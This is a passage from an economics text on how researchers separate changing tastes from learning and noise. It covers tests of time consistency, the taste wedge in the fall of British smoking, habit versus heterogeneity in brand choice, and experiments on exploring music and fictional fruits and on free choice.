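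Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem applies when the options lie along one dimension, such as the amount consumed in period two, and the later rankings are strict and *single-peaked*. A ranking is single-peaked if it has a favourite amount and the alternatives get worse with distance from it in either direction. If the researcher knows the complete advance ranking, the data rule out time consistency if and only if they contain a certain reversal, meaning that the person ranked some option at least as high as another in advance but ranks it lower later with probability one. If the researcher knows only part of the advance ranking, the data can also rule out time consistency through a cycle, in which each option beats the one before it either in advance or with certainty later, and the first beats the last. A companion theorem also assumes that utility is strictly concave. The data then fit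 time consistency if and only if the advance ranking and the later rankings are all single-peaked and no reversal is certain.

This is a demanding standard. Imagine many people with the same tastes and prospects who all plan to consume 40 in period two. If they all end up consuming less than 40, they are not time-consistent. But time consistency can still explain the data if 99% consume less, as long as the other 1% consume 40 or more. The proportions do not matter because the researcher sees only how people rank the options later, not how strongly they prefer one to another. The few who did not cut back may have been in a state where cutting back would have made them much worse off, and everyone had to allow for that state when planning.

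Strack and Taubinsky illustrate this with a well-known experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998), which many researchers have taken as evidence of time inconsistency. About 50% of participants chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one a week in advance, but only about 20% did so when they could choose again on the day. Time-consistent people could produce the same result. Suppose they have an 80% chance of being in a normal state, in which the unhealthy snack is better by 1, and a 20% chance of feeling gorged, in which it is worse by 5. Someone who does not yet know her state should choose the healthy snack, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If 38% of people do not know their state in advance and 62% do, the share choosing the healthy snack is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50%, in advance and 20% on the day. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches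 the other way.

Nina would fail the test if nothing uncertain happened between the two periods, because everyone with her tastes would plan 40 and consume 15. Strack and Taubinsky know of no real study whose data contain a cycle or a reversal that was certain to happen. They also cite a study by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger that measured, on two occasions, people's tendency to switch towards unhealthy food. The correlation between the occasions was 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences between people explained 4% to 11% of the variation. Passing influences and new information could account for much of the rest.

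Estimates of how inconsistent people are depend just as heavily on assumptions about information. In one of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, people plan to do half of a task at the earlier of two dates, but when that date arrives they do 45% on average. The researcher wants to estimate β, the weight people give to later costs relative to immediate ones. If people have present bias, β is below 1. Strack and Taubinsky try fourteen sets of assumptions about what people learn and when, and about how quickly effort becomes more costly. All fit the data exactly, but they give values of β from 0.15 to 8.17.

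Adding data on who accepts a commitment narrows the possibilities in some cases but does not generally identify β. People who expect useful news have a reason to keep their options open, even if they also expect to be tempted, and some people accept commitments by mistake. Asking people in advance for a plan that covers the relevant news seems more promising. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, a working paper that combines brokerage data with experiments, finds that people plan to keep taking risks after gains and to stop after losses. In practice, they cash in gains early and keep taking risks after losses, and more of them accept a risk when they can commit to their original strategy. Their plans already allowed for gains and losses, so a gain or loss alone is no reason to revise them. But investors may have learned other things about their shares in the meantime.

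Strack and Taubinsky still think revised plans can be useful evidence. They think it is probably no coincidence that the reversals in most studies favour immediate gratification. They also show that researchers can measure inconsistency by having people express their preferences in money. Suppose that a person would give up $1 in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is a 0.8 probability that she would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead, and a 0.2 probability that she would pay $5 to get the healthy one. Her average value for the healthy snack on the day is then 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20. If she were time-consistent, it would equal the $1 she was willing to give up in advance.

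The identifying assumption is that an extra dollar is worth the same to her whether or not she is hungry, and that she learns nothing during the week that changes its value. This is plausible for a few dollars that she will receive or pay much later, but less so for large sums paid soon, because she may find out in the meantime that she is short of cash. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki's test for learning about fixed tastes instead uses choices between fixed and varying consumption streams.

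## The fall in smoking: prices, tastes and health information

Between 1980 and 2000, tobacco in Britain became much more expensive relative to other goods, people learned more about what smoking does to the body, and they smoked less. In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) asked how much of the fall came from prices and how much from changed tastes. They looked for patterns of purchases that unchanged tastes could not explain, and then for the smallest change in tastes that would explain them.

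### When purchases contradict each other

Their method starts from *revealed preference*, the idea that people show what they prefer by what they buy. If a person buys one basket of goods when a second would have cost no more, he likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, he likes the first more. Otherwise he could have bought the second, spent the money left over on a little extra of everything and been better off.

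Suppose that Tom buys only packs of cigarettes and units of other goods.

| | Price of a pack | Price of other goods | Tom buys | He spends | The other year's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | £2 | £1 | 10 packs, 10 other | £30 | £24 |
| Year 2 | £1 | £1 | 4 packs, 16 other | £20 | £20 |

In year 1 Tom paid £30 when he could have had the year-2 basket for £24, so he preferred the year-1 basket. In year 2 the two baskets cost the same and he bought the year-2 basket, so he liked it at least as much as the year-1 basket. No fixed utility function can make both statements true. If he had instead bought 12 packs and 8 other goods in year 2, there would be no contradiction, because that basket would have cost £32 in year 1, more than he spent.

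With more baskets, a contradiction can run through a chain, as when someone reveals that he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* forbids all such cycles. Anyone who maximises a fixed utility function, and always prefers more to less, obeys it. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is more surprising. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the theorem, if a person's purchases obey the axiom, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every basket the best he could afford. The purchases obey the axiom exactly when there are numbers Uₜ and λₜ > 0 for each period such that, for every pair of periods s and t,

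Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ · pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ).

Here Uₜ is the utility of the basket qₜ, λₜ is the utility of an extra pound in period t, and pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) is how much more basket s costs than basket t at period-t prices. For Tom, the inequalities require U₂ ≤ U₁ − 6λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂, which cannot both hold.

Afriat's theorem needs the assumption that people prefer more to less, because a person indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. Consistent purchases also do not prove that tastes stayed fixed, since Nina's spending fitted a fixed utility function even though her tastes changed.

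### The smallest change of taste

To allow for a change of taste, Adams and colleagues write utility in period t as v(q) + αₜq¹, where q¹ is the amount of tobacco in the basket. The base utility v never changes. The taste term αₜ is how much more or less a unit of tobacco is worth in period t than it is under v. The inequalities become

vₛ ≤ vₜ + λₜ · pₜ·(qₛ − qₜ) − αₜ(q¹ₛ − q¹ₜ), with αₜ ≤ λₜp¹ₜ.

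The last condition ensures that more tobacco never lowers base utility. If every αₜ is zero, these are Afriat's inequalities again.

Utility has no natural zero or unit, so for Tom we can set v₁ = 0 and λ₁ = 1, and measure his taste relative to year 1 by setting α₁ = 0. His purchases then require 6α₂ ≤ v₂ ≤ −6, so α₂ is at most −1. A fall of exactly 1 is enough, since a pack could be worth 2 to him in year 1 and 1 in year 2, with a unit of other goods worth 1 in both. With many periods, a computer finds the numbers that satisfy all the inequalities and minimize the sum of the squared taste terms.

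The result is a lower bound on the fall in Tom's taste. A fall of exactly 1 would make him indifferent in year 2 between the basket he bought that year and the one he bought the year before. If he preferred the new basket, his taste fell by more than 1.

The method also attributes to prices any change they could explain. Suppose the price of a pack had risen from £1 to £2 and Tom had cut down from 10 packs to 4. The method would find no change of taste, even if he had come to hate the smell. With only two goods, purchases are inconsistent with fixed tastes only if a person buys more of a good after its relative price has risen, or less after it has fallen.

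Adams and colleagues divide the taste term by λₜ to express it in money, and call the result the taste wedge. A negative wedge works like a tax, because the person buys what someone with the base taste would buy if tobacco cost p¹ₜ − αₜ/λₜ. If an extra pound is worth as much to Tom in year 2 as in year 1, he acts as if a £1 pack cost £2. But his purchases determine only the smallest α₂, not λ₂, so they do not determine the size of the wedge. Blundell (2017) discusses the study in the lecture *Consumer Behaviour and Revealed Preference* and leaves recovering λₜ to future work.

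The main identifying assumption is that only the taste for tobacco changed. Tom's purchases are explained equally well if his taste for cigarettes stayed the same and each unit of other goods became worth 1 more to him. Adams and colleagues prove that a changing taste for a single good can explain any finite set of purchases, as long as the person buys a different amount of that good in every period. Purchases alone therefore cannot show that tobacco was the wrong choice. Adams and colleagues chose it because people had become more aware of its harm.

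### British smokers from 1980 to 2000

The data come from the Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of about 7,000 British households a year. Adams and colleagues used data from every second year from 1980 to 2000 and followed people who were between 25 and 35 in 1980. Their low-education group had left school at or before 15, the legal minimum at the time, and their high-education group had stayed longer. They divided spending into tobacco and other nondurable goods.

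The survey interviewed different households each year, so no household's purchases could be compared with its own earlier ones. Adams and colleagues instead followed percentiles of tobacco's share of the budget within each education group. They called the 55th percentile light smokers, the 65th moderate smokers and the 75th heavy smokers. This treats whoever is at a given percentile as the same person every year, which is right only if changes in taste never alter who smokes more than whom.

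Rising incomes caused another problem. If people can afford more every year, their new baskets were out of reach before, and their purchases can hardly contradict each other. The researchers therefore estimated what each group would have bought with a budget just large enough to buy the basket from the previous survey. At these budgets, the estimated shares spent on tobacco were:

| | Low education, 1980 | Low education, 2000 | High education, 1980 | High education, 2000 |
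|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smokers | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate smokers | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy smokers | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

(The paper prints the 7.1% as 0.708, evidently a misprint for 0.0708.) Tobacco's relative price rose, so the quantities fell by more than the shares suggest.

Adams and colleagues concluded that higher prices alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any group, and that some change in tastes was also required. Tastes moved further away from tobacco in the high-education group, though the difference between education groups was statistically significant only for light and moderate smokers, not heavy smokers. Among heavy smokers with little education, the taste wedge was not significantly different from zero in several of the years. Blundell summarises the results by saying that relative prices can largely explain smoking in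 low-education households, while taste changes were key to the decline in more educated ones. Neither source gives the percentage of the fall due to each cause, and a lower bound on taste change is not enough to calculate it.

The conclusion that every group's tastes changed is weaker than it sounds. If smoking fell steadily while its relative price rose steadily, fixed tastes could explain the fall, so that pattern can't be the source of the estimated taste terms. Some of them may come from years in which a group's estimated purchases rose despite the higher price. Light smokers with more education, for example, went from spending nothing on tobacco in 1994 to 0.4% of their budget in 1996 and back to nothing in 1998. Changes this small may be sampling error, which the researchers allowed for by repeating the estimates on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

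Adams and colleagues gave all six groups the same base utility and measured every taste term relative to the taste of low-education heavy smokers in 1980. A negative term for light smokers therefore partly reflects that they never liked tobacco as much as heavy smokers did. The change in a group's taste term over the twenty years is better evidence of changing tastes than its size in any one year.

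People who drink more also tend to smoke more, so the researchers repeated the analysis separately for light and heavy drinkers, leaving out light smokers. Tastes again typically changed less in the low-education group, and they hardly changed among heavy smokers who drank heavily. But the paper is inconsistent about which groups show a significant difference by education. The results section reports one only among moderate smokers who drank little, whereas the conclusion reports one for every group except heavy smokers who drank heavily.

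The inequalities also leave out habit. Adams and colleagues cite evidence that habits weaken over the two years between surveys, but a smoker who took addiction into account when deciding how much to smoke, as in the theory of rational addiction, could still appear to have changed tastes.

### A change of taste or a change of belief

Suppose Tom's enjoyment of each pack is worth 3 to him. He believes that each pack adds 1 in 100,000 to his chance of a fatal disease, an outcome he values at −100,000. A pack is then worth 3 − 1 = 2. If he reads that the risk is twice as high, a pack is worth 3 − 2 = 1, and the method reports a taste change of −1. It reports the same change if his belief stays the same and his enjoyment falls from 3 to 2. The taste term measures the change in his derived preference for cigarettes, whatever caused it.

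Adams and colleagues use "taste" in this broader sense. They describe a health campaign as a kind of "taste-tax" because it cultivates a negative taste for tobacco. In two British surveys they report, the share of more educated people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45.2% in 1984 to 83.3% in 1996. Among less educated people it rose from 39.8% to 72.4%, so the gap grew from 5.4 to 10.9 percentage points. They take this pattern to suggest a link between learning about the risk and changes in taste, and leave a formal test to later work. But if learning does explain the wedge, many smokers' tastes in the narrower sense may not have changed.

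These surveys are weak evidence for either reading. The paper reports a 1984 figure of 25.8% for the whole sample, which cannot be an average of 45.2% and 39.8%. Knowing that someone agrees that smoking causes heart disease also does not tell us how large they think the risk is. And the paper does not report heavy smokers' beliefs separately. It suggests that their tastes were stable because nicotine addiction is partly genetic, but they may also have learned less or taken the warnings less seriously.

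*Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (Viscusi 1990) measured beliefs about the risk of lung cancer from smoking in a national survey of 3,119 people. Those who thought the risk was higher were less likely to smoke, as one would expect if beliefs affect smoking. But smokers and nonsmokers alike greatly overestimated the risk, which makes it hard to blame smoking on ignorance of the danger. Viscusi also expressed the effect of cigarette taxes as an equivalent increase in perceived risk. The taste wedge does the reverse, expressing a change in beliefs as a tax.

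Whether smokers overestimate the risk depends on how the researcher measures it. *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking* (Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues, 2017) reports on three American surveys, conducted in 2000, 2006 and 2009. Respondents estimated how many of 1,000 people who had never smoked would get lung cancer, and how many of 1,000 who had smoked a pack a day for 20 years from the age of 20. Someone who answers 100 and 300 puts a smoker's risk at 30%, the increase due to smoking at 20 percentage points and the ratio of the two risks at 3. Only the ratio was associated in the expected way with both starting and quitting, and most people considerably underestimated it. A researcher who recorded only the perceived risk to smokers could therefore miss a change in the perceived ratio and mistake its effect on smoking for a change in tastes.

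Causation could also run the other way. Krosnick and colleagues note that people may adjust their beliefs to justify smoking or not smoking. If Tom stopped smoking because he no longer enjoyed it, and only then decided that cigarettes were very dangerous, a survey would show an increase in his perceived risk even though his taste had changed first.

Beliefs seem able to explain large differences in smoking. In *Why Do Europeans Smoke More than Americans?*, Cutler and Glaeser (2009) attribute almost half of the gap between the two populations to differences in beliefs about the health effects. They compare places, though, and the British question is about change over time. To answer it, a researcher would need to record the same people's purchases and perceived risks over several years, and include perceived risk in the utility function. If a taste term were still needed to explain the purchases,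 it would be better evidence of a change in taste. Even so, it could reflect a greater dread of disease, like Ana's dread of food poisoning, rather than less enjoyment of smoking.

Adams and colleagues wanted to help governments choose between health campaigns and taxes, and the cause of the wedge matters for that choice. In 1996, more than a quarter of less educated people still did not accept that smoking causes heart disease. If beliefs drove the fall in smoking, convincing these people could reduce smoking further. If the remaining smokers know the risk and like cigarettes enough to smoke anyway, a campaign would change little, but a higher price could still lead them to smoke less.

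## Repeat purchases: habit, lasting differences or learning

Adams and colleagues' method leaves out habit, but habit is hard to ignore in a supermarket, where shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. Researchers call this pattern *inertia* and have three main explanations for it. The first is *habit*, in which tastes change because buying a brand makes a shopper value it more afterwards. In the other two, tastes stay fixed. Shoppers may have differed all along, so that someone who bought a brand last week has probably always liked it. Or they may still be learning which brand they like, and stay with one that turned out well.

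Levine and Seiler point out that when buying habits are strong, a firm can attract customers with a temporary discount and keep them after it raises the price again. If repeat purchases instead reflect lasting differences in preferences, most of those customers will go back to the brand they prefer.

### State dependence and heterogeneity

The economist James Heckman distinguished two reasons why people who have done something before are more likely to do it again. Under *state dependence*, doing it changed their later behaviour, so an otherwise identical person who had not done it would now act differently. Under *heterogeneity*, people differ in lasting ways that the researcher does not see and that explain both their earlier and later behaviour. Habit and learning are both forms of state dependence, because a shopper who had bought another brand would have formed a different habit or learned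 something different.

Heterogeneity can easily look like habit. Suppose a shop sells two brands of orange juice, A and B, at the same price. Half of the shoppers buy A with probability 0.8 every week, and the other half buy it with probability 0.2. Nobody's taste changes and nobody learns anything. Among those who bought A last week, 80% are of the type that likes A, so the share who buy it again is

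0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Among those who bought B last week, only 32% buy A this week. In a second hypothetical town, all shoppers are alike and have no lasting preference for either brand, but each has a 68% chance of buying last week's brand again. Two weeks of purchases look exactly the same in both towns.

A third week separates them. The probability of buying A is then:

| Last two purchases | Two unchanging types | Habit |
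|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| B, then A | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| A, then B | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| B, then B | 0.24 | 0.32 |

If shoppers differ only in their fixed tastes, the order of their earlier purchases doesn't help predict their next one, whereas with this kind of habit only the latest purchase matters. This comparison assumes that each shopper's taste stays fixed. If people go off a brand for a few weeks and then come back to it, a recent purchase is a better guide to their present taste than an older one, so the order matters even without habit.

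The town with two types can also look like a town where shoppers are learning what they like. The probability that a shopper buys A is 0.50 if we know nothing about her, 0.68 if she has just bought it once, 0.76 after two purchases in a row and 0.79 after three. She seems to be growing surer that she likes A, but her own probability of buying it has not changed. The estimate rises because the researcher is learning which type she probably is.

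### Orange juice and margarine

Researchers commonly model the value of brand j on a shopping trip as

uⱼ = γⱼ − α·pⱼ + λ·Lⱼ + noise,

where γⱼ is how much the shopper likes the brand, pⱼ is its price, and Lⱼ is 1 if she bought it last time and 0 otherwise. The number λ measures the effect of the last purchase. With the usual logit noise, a λ of 0.75 produces the repeat rate of 0.68 in the town with habits. If α is 1.5 per dollar, the other brand has to be 50 cents cheaper to cancel the effect.

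A researcher who applied this model to the town with two types and assumed that all shoppers had the same γ would also estimate λ at 0.75, although its true value there is zero. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the model accounts for differences between shoppers.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, studied this problem using household purchases of orange juice and margarine. They found that inertia remained after they controlled flexibly for differences in taste, and that it did not come from autocorrelated taste shocks, which are temporary likes and dislikes that last for several shopping trips.

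That left state dependence, for which Dubé and colleagues considered three causes. The first was loyalty, by which they mean that past purchases or consumption change preferences. The second was search costs, since a shopper may stay with a brand to save the effort of finding out about others. The effect of search costs should shrink when the shop makes comparison easy, for instance by displaying a rival brand prominently. The third was learning, whose effect should fade as a household gains experience, because a shopper who has used a brand for years has little left to find out about it. Loyalty can persist even when shoppers are experienced and comparison is easy. They concluded that their data were consistent with loyalty but not with search or learning.

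Even so, λ may not measure liking. Adding 0.75 to the value of the last brand has the same effect on choices as subtracting 0.75 from every other brand, once the γs are adjusted to match. So we can't tell from purchases of this kind whether the shopper has come to like her usual juice more or dislikes switching.

Another difficulty is that the researcher doesn't see what a household bought before the first recorded trip, and that earlier purchase is related to the household's tastes. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that popular simple solutions can bias the estimate of state dependence by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5, even when the records are fairly long.

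### What purchases can show without a full model

Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, asked how much researchers can learn about habit from purchases alone. They define a shopper as acting from habit if she buys A when her last brand was A, but would have bought something else if her last brand had been different. Researchers never see what she would have bought in that second case. Kong and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, purchase records are always compatible with no habit at all, because each shopper might have made the same choice whatever she had bought before. Their proof allows tastes to vary freely from trip to trip, which the table above did not.

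They illustrate this with two shoppers, each of whom can stand for a large group. One buys A, A, A and the other buys A, B, B. The share of choices made from habit, averaged over the second and third trips, could be anything from zero to three quarters.

Prices can narrow this range. Suppose that B was expensive for the first group and cheap for the second on the second trip, and that both groups faced the same prices on the third, with B relatively cheap. Everyone in the first group bought A on both trips, and everyone in the second bought B on both. The identifying assumption is that past prices affect present choices only through the brand bought last, so the two groups have the same mixture of dispositions on the third trip. Everyone in both groups would therefore have bought whichever brand they bought last, and all the third-trip choices come from habit.

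Other assumptions can give conflicting answers. Suppose one shopper buys A, A, B and another buys A, B, B. If the mixture of dispositions is the same on both later trips, exactly half of the choices on those trips come from habit. One of the two shoppers buys A after A on the second trip, so one must be disposed to do so on the third. It cannot be the first shopper, who bought B after A on that trip, so it must be the second, who bought B after B but would have bought A after A. That purchase was habit, and because the mixture is the same, so was one of the two purchases on the second trip. Now assume instead that if everyone had last bought the same brand, the people who actually bought B would be at least as inclined towards B as those who did not. The first shopper bought B on the third trip after buying A, so the second would have done so too, and his purchase was not habit. Only the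 first shopper's second purchase could then be habit, so the share is at most a quarter. Both assumptions sound mild, but they cannot both hold for these purchases.

Kong and colleagues applied restrictions of this kind to several categories of packaged goods with established brands. They report that habit accounted for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of choices across the categories. The assumption that the mixture of dispositions is stable also excludes learning, because learners' dispositions change as they gain experience. That assumption is easier to accept for brands that have been sold for years than for new ones.

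### Hurricanes and bottled water

A cleaner test would be to make randomly chosen customers switch brands and then track what they buy next. *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, by Levine and Seiler, uses hurricanes as a substitute for this random assignment. Demand for bottled water rises sharply before a hurricane, shops run out of some brands, and households buy brands they would not otherwise have bought. If a purchase creates a habit, some of these households should keep buying the new brand after shops restock.

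Loyalty fell sharply during the weeks of shortages, but purchases returned to their earlier course immediately afterwards. Levine and Seiler could not reject the hypothesis of no state dependence. When they used the common method, based on price changes over time and a model of choice, they found positive state dependence in the same product category.

This result is a reason for caution about estimates from the common method, including those for orange juice. It does not refute them, since people may form habits about juice and not about water, and failing to detect an effect does not show that it is zero. The result also bears on learning. Households that had underrated another brand of water had a chance to find out, yet the hurricanes had no detectable effect on what they bought later, perhaps because there is little to learn about bottled water.

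### Asking shoppers which brands they like

Many marketing studies assume that learning explains repeat purchases. In the models that Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013) survey in *Learning Models*, consumers have incomplete information about products and learn more over time. A researcher who uses such a model has to assume what each shopper believed at the start. If the researcher assumes that everyone started with the same belief, a shopper who always preferred A will seem to have discovered that preference during the study, like the shoppers in the town with two types.

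*Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models* addresses this with an unusual data set that contains a group of consumers' purchases and their answers to a survey about the brands. The survey lets the researchers measure differences in preference that they would otherwise have to infer from purchases. The measured brand beliefs predicted choices quite well. When the researchers left them out, their model "vastly overstated" learning about packaged goods. Including them greatly reduced the evidence of learning in the group and substantially changed the pattern of learning in individuals.

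*Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models*, an earlier study, also combined a survey with purchases from the same people and found a similar error in estimates of habit. The standard model underestimated the importance of people's brand preferences and overestimated both the importance of loyalty and shoppers' sensitivity to price.

The surveys help only if people's answers measure preferences that existed before the purchases being explained. A shopper may have come to like A through buying it repeatedly, or she may have tried it last year and learned that it was good. Her survey answer would then reflect habit or learning, and a model that treated it as a fixed difference between shoppers would understate both. The surveys are still good evidence that purchase records alone can mislead, because the estimates changed so much when the researchers added the survey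 answers.

### Advertisements for a new yogurt

Learning should be easier to find when a product is new. In *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, Ackerberg (2001) studied whether advertisements for a new yogurt informed people about it or gave it prestige. Advertisements that tell people that the yogurt exists, or what it is like, should mainly affect those who have never tried it, while advertisements that give it prestige should affect experienced buyers too, since prestige adds to the value of eating it.

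Adamopoulos (2011), in lecture slides on Ackerberg's paper, describes the data as purchases, prices and television viewing for 2,000 households in two markets from 1986 to 1988. The brand, Yoplait 150, suited the test because nobody had experience of it at the start and because yogurt spoils too quickly for households to stockpile.

The model estimates how much advertising raises the value of buying the yogurt, separately for the two kinds of buyer:

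| | Simple model | Model with lasting differences between households |
|---|---|---|
| Never tried it | 2.04 (0.72) | 2.31 (0.78) |
| Have tried it | 0.90 (0.64) | 0.43 (1.21) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. The second column matters because households with experience of the yogurt are mostly households that were inclined to buy it. For the average person who had not tried it, one more 30-second commercial a week raised the probability of purchase as much as a 10-cent price cut. Ackerberg concluded that the advertisements worked mainly by informing people.

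The estimates suggest this, but the one for experienced buyers is imprecise. In the model with lasting differences, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.9 to 2.8, which includes the estimate for people who had never tried the yogurt, so advertising might have affected both groups equally. A later paper, Ackerberg's *Advertising, Learning, and Consumer Choice in Experience Good Markets*, modelled the learning process explicitly and again found that advertising's primary effect was to inform consumers.

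The test also assumes that prestige affects people who have eaten the yogurt about as much as people who have not. If the prestige fades once people try the yogurt, an advertisement that offers only prestige will affect mainly new buyers, and the test will wrongly classify it as informative. The test could also mistake the effect of a false belief for prestige. Stigler and Becker allowed for advertising that creates unfounded beliefs, such as that the yogurt prevents colds. Eating the yogurt cannot correct that belief, so an advertisement that spread it could affect experienced buyers too.

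### Fifty choices of music

A recent laboratory experiment with music measured how much people enjoyed what they had just chosen, which none of the studies above did. In it, 140 people, mostly university students, each made 50 choices among four styles. After each choice they heard a one-minute sample of the style and rated it on a 10-point scale. They did not know in advance which piece they would hear. Of the participants, 68 chose among familiar styles (pop/rock, classical, rap/R&B and jazz/blues), and the other 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia.

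To encourage careful ratings, the experimenters gave each participant a recording of ten of the pieces they had heard. They chose the pieces by drawing five random sets of ten rounds and using the set with the highest average rating.

The experimenters treat the task as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and learns about each one only by playing it. Playing the machine that seems best earns the most now, but trying another may reveal a better one. In the experiment, the styles are the machines and enjoyment is the payout.

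Their model gives each participant a fixed average taste for each style. Individual pieces vary around that average, and participants revise their estimate of it after each one:

new estimate = (1 − ρ) × old estimate + ρ × liking for the latest piece.

The weight ρ falls as a participant hears more pieces. If her initial uncertainty about her average taste is as large as the variation between pieces, ρ is 1/2 for the first piece, 1/3 for the second and 1/11 for the tenth. With these weights, a participant who expects to rate jazz 4 and rates the first piece 8 raises her estimate to 6. If she rates the next piece 3, her estimate falls to 5.

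Enjoyment can also decline because people tire of a style. The model therefore adds α/(1 + n) to the enjoyment of a piece, where n is the number of times the participant has heard the style, including the current hearing. The experimenters estimated α at 1.84 for the familiar styles taken together, so this bonus was 0.92 points at the first hearing and 0.31 at the fifth.

The ratings let the experimenters estimate tiring separately from learning. If we saw only that a participant chose pop ten times and then jazz, we couldn't tell whether she had tired of pop, was finding out about jazz, or had chosen at random. If her ratings of pop had been falling, tiring would be more plausible. The experimenters estimated tastes and tiring from the ratings, then used the choices to estimate how uncertain participants were at first and how much they explored.

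Participants tried a wide range of music styles for about 12 rounds and then concentrated on fewer, and they concentrated more when the styles were familiar. The experimenters measured concentration by adding the squares of each style's share of a person's choices, which gives 0.25 for an even split and 1 for a single style. Between the first 12 rounds and the next 13, average concentration rose from 0.42 to 0.54 with familiar music and from 0.29 to 0.37 with unfamiliar music, and it hardly changed after that.

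Even so, participants chose a style other than the one the model predicted they would enjoy most in 61.5% of choices among unfamiliar styles and 44.7% among familiar ones. Choosing at random among four styles would give 75%. The experimenters interpret these departures as exploration. In their best-fitting model, exploration declines over the rounds, which ordinary noise would not be expected to do. The higher figure for unfamiliar music also fits the idea that people explore more when they have more to learn.

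But some of these choices probably reflected noise or a wish for variety. Participants kept exploring until the end, when they had little time left to use what they had learned. The best prediction also comes from the model, so if the model is wrong about what a participant expected to enjoy, a sensible choice can look like a departure from that prediction.

Familiarity did not guarantee that people knew their tastes. Participants in the familiar group enjoyed classical music and jazz more than their estimated expectations, and pop/rock less. But the experimenters estimated those expected ratings from how often people said they listened to each style, and someone may seldom listen to jazz simply because her friends never play it.

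The experiment cannot show that tastes were stable, because the model assumes they were. Apart from its allowance for tiring, the model would have to attribute a real change in liking to learning or to chance variation between pieces. Average ratings fell in the second half for both groups, which could be partly due to sore ears or stricter use of the scale. An hour is also too short to test Stigler and Becker's account of music, in which listeners build up skill over years. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki's test for learning about fixed tastes uses patterns in choices rather than ratings.

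### Tastes that people never discover

In the music experiment, nobody knew the participants' true tastes. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig ran an experiment with fictional fruits and assigned the values themselves, so they could check what each participant had failed to learn. Participants could also always buy "bread", which they knew was worth 65 points. They played for 10 or 20 rounds and could afford three or six units in each round.

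In 21% of choices, participants picked a fruit they had already tried when they knew that another available one was worth more. Neither exploration nor caution about the unknown can explain these choices, so Delaney and colleagues treat them as errors. Most of the errors were small, with a difference of less than 10 points between the two fruits.

By the end of 20 rounds, participants had seen 98.5% of the goods on average but tried only about 87%. Half of them had tried every good, compared with 16% of those who played only 10 rounds. People were less likely to try a good when their initial guess about it was low, when it rarely appeared, or when the alternatives looked attractive.

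To find out who might never learn more, Delaney and colleagues looked for participants who had tried every fruit they expected to be better than bread, but had missed at least one that really was better. A person in this position who considers only the current round has no reason to try anything else. After 20 rounds, 32.8% of participants were in this position. The share falls to 12.4% when counting only those who had also tried every fruit that a far-sighted person might think worth testing.

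Three quarters of the participants who played 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last five, yet their guesses about untried fruits at the end were too low by about 15 points on average. Giving each participant one unit of an untried fruit would show whether she had avoided it because she underestimated it or because it was worth little to her.

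## Does choosing something make people like it more?

Participants in the fruit experiment learned from a choice because they then "ate" what they had chosen. Many psychologists believe that the choice itself can change people's preferences, even before they receive what they chose. If so, researchers who measure preferences by asking people to choose may change those preferences.

### The free-choice experiment

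The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the *free-choice experiment* in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, such as posters, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate all the items again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The *spread* is the rise plus the fall. If someone rates two posters 5, picks one, and then rates it 6 and the other 4.5, the spread is 1.5.

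For decades, psychologists took a positive average spread as evidence that choosing had changed people's preferences. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of *cognitive dissonance* offered one explanation. Someone who picks one of two similar posters has given up the good features of the other and accepted the bad features of her own. Festinger thought this caused discomfort, which she relieves by coming to like her own poster more and the other less. Daryl Bem's *self-perception theory*, which he proposed as an alternative in 1967, says that people infer their own preferences from what they do, much as they infer other people's. Both theories assume that there is a change to explain, though Festinger's treats it as something close to a change of taste and Bem's as learning about one's own tastes.

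### How fixed preferences produce a spread

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the experiment would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose that everyone in a group values poster A at 6 and poster B at 4, but that their ratings are noisy. We look only at the people who happened to rate both posters 5 the first time. When they choose, 80% pick A and 20% pick B. Their second ratings are correct on average, so A now gets 6 and B gets 4, whichever poster they picked. The chosen poster is therefore 2 points ahead for most people and 2 points behind for the rest, and the average gap is

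0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

The gap between the two posters' ratings grew from zero to 1.2, so the spread is 1.2. The chosen poster seems to have risen from 5 to 5.6 and the rejected one to have fallen from 5 to 4.4.

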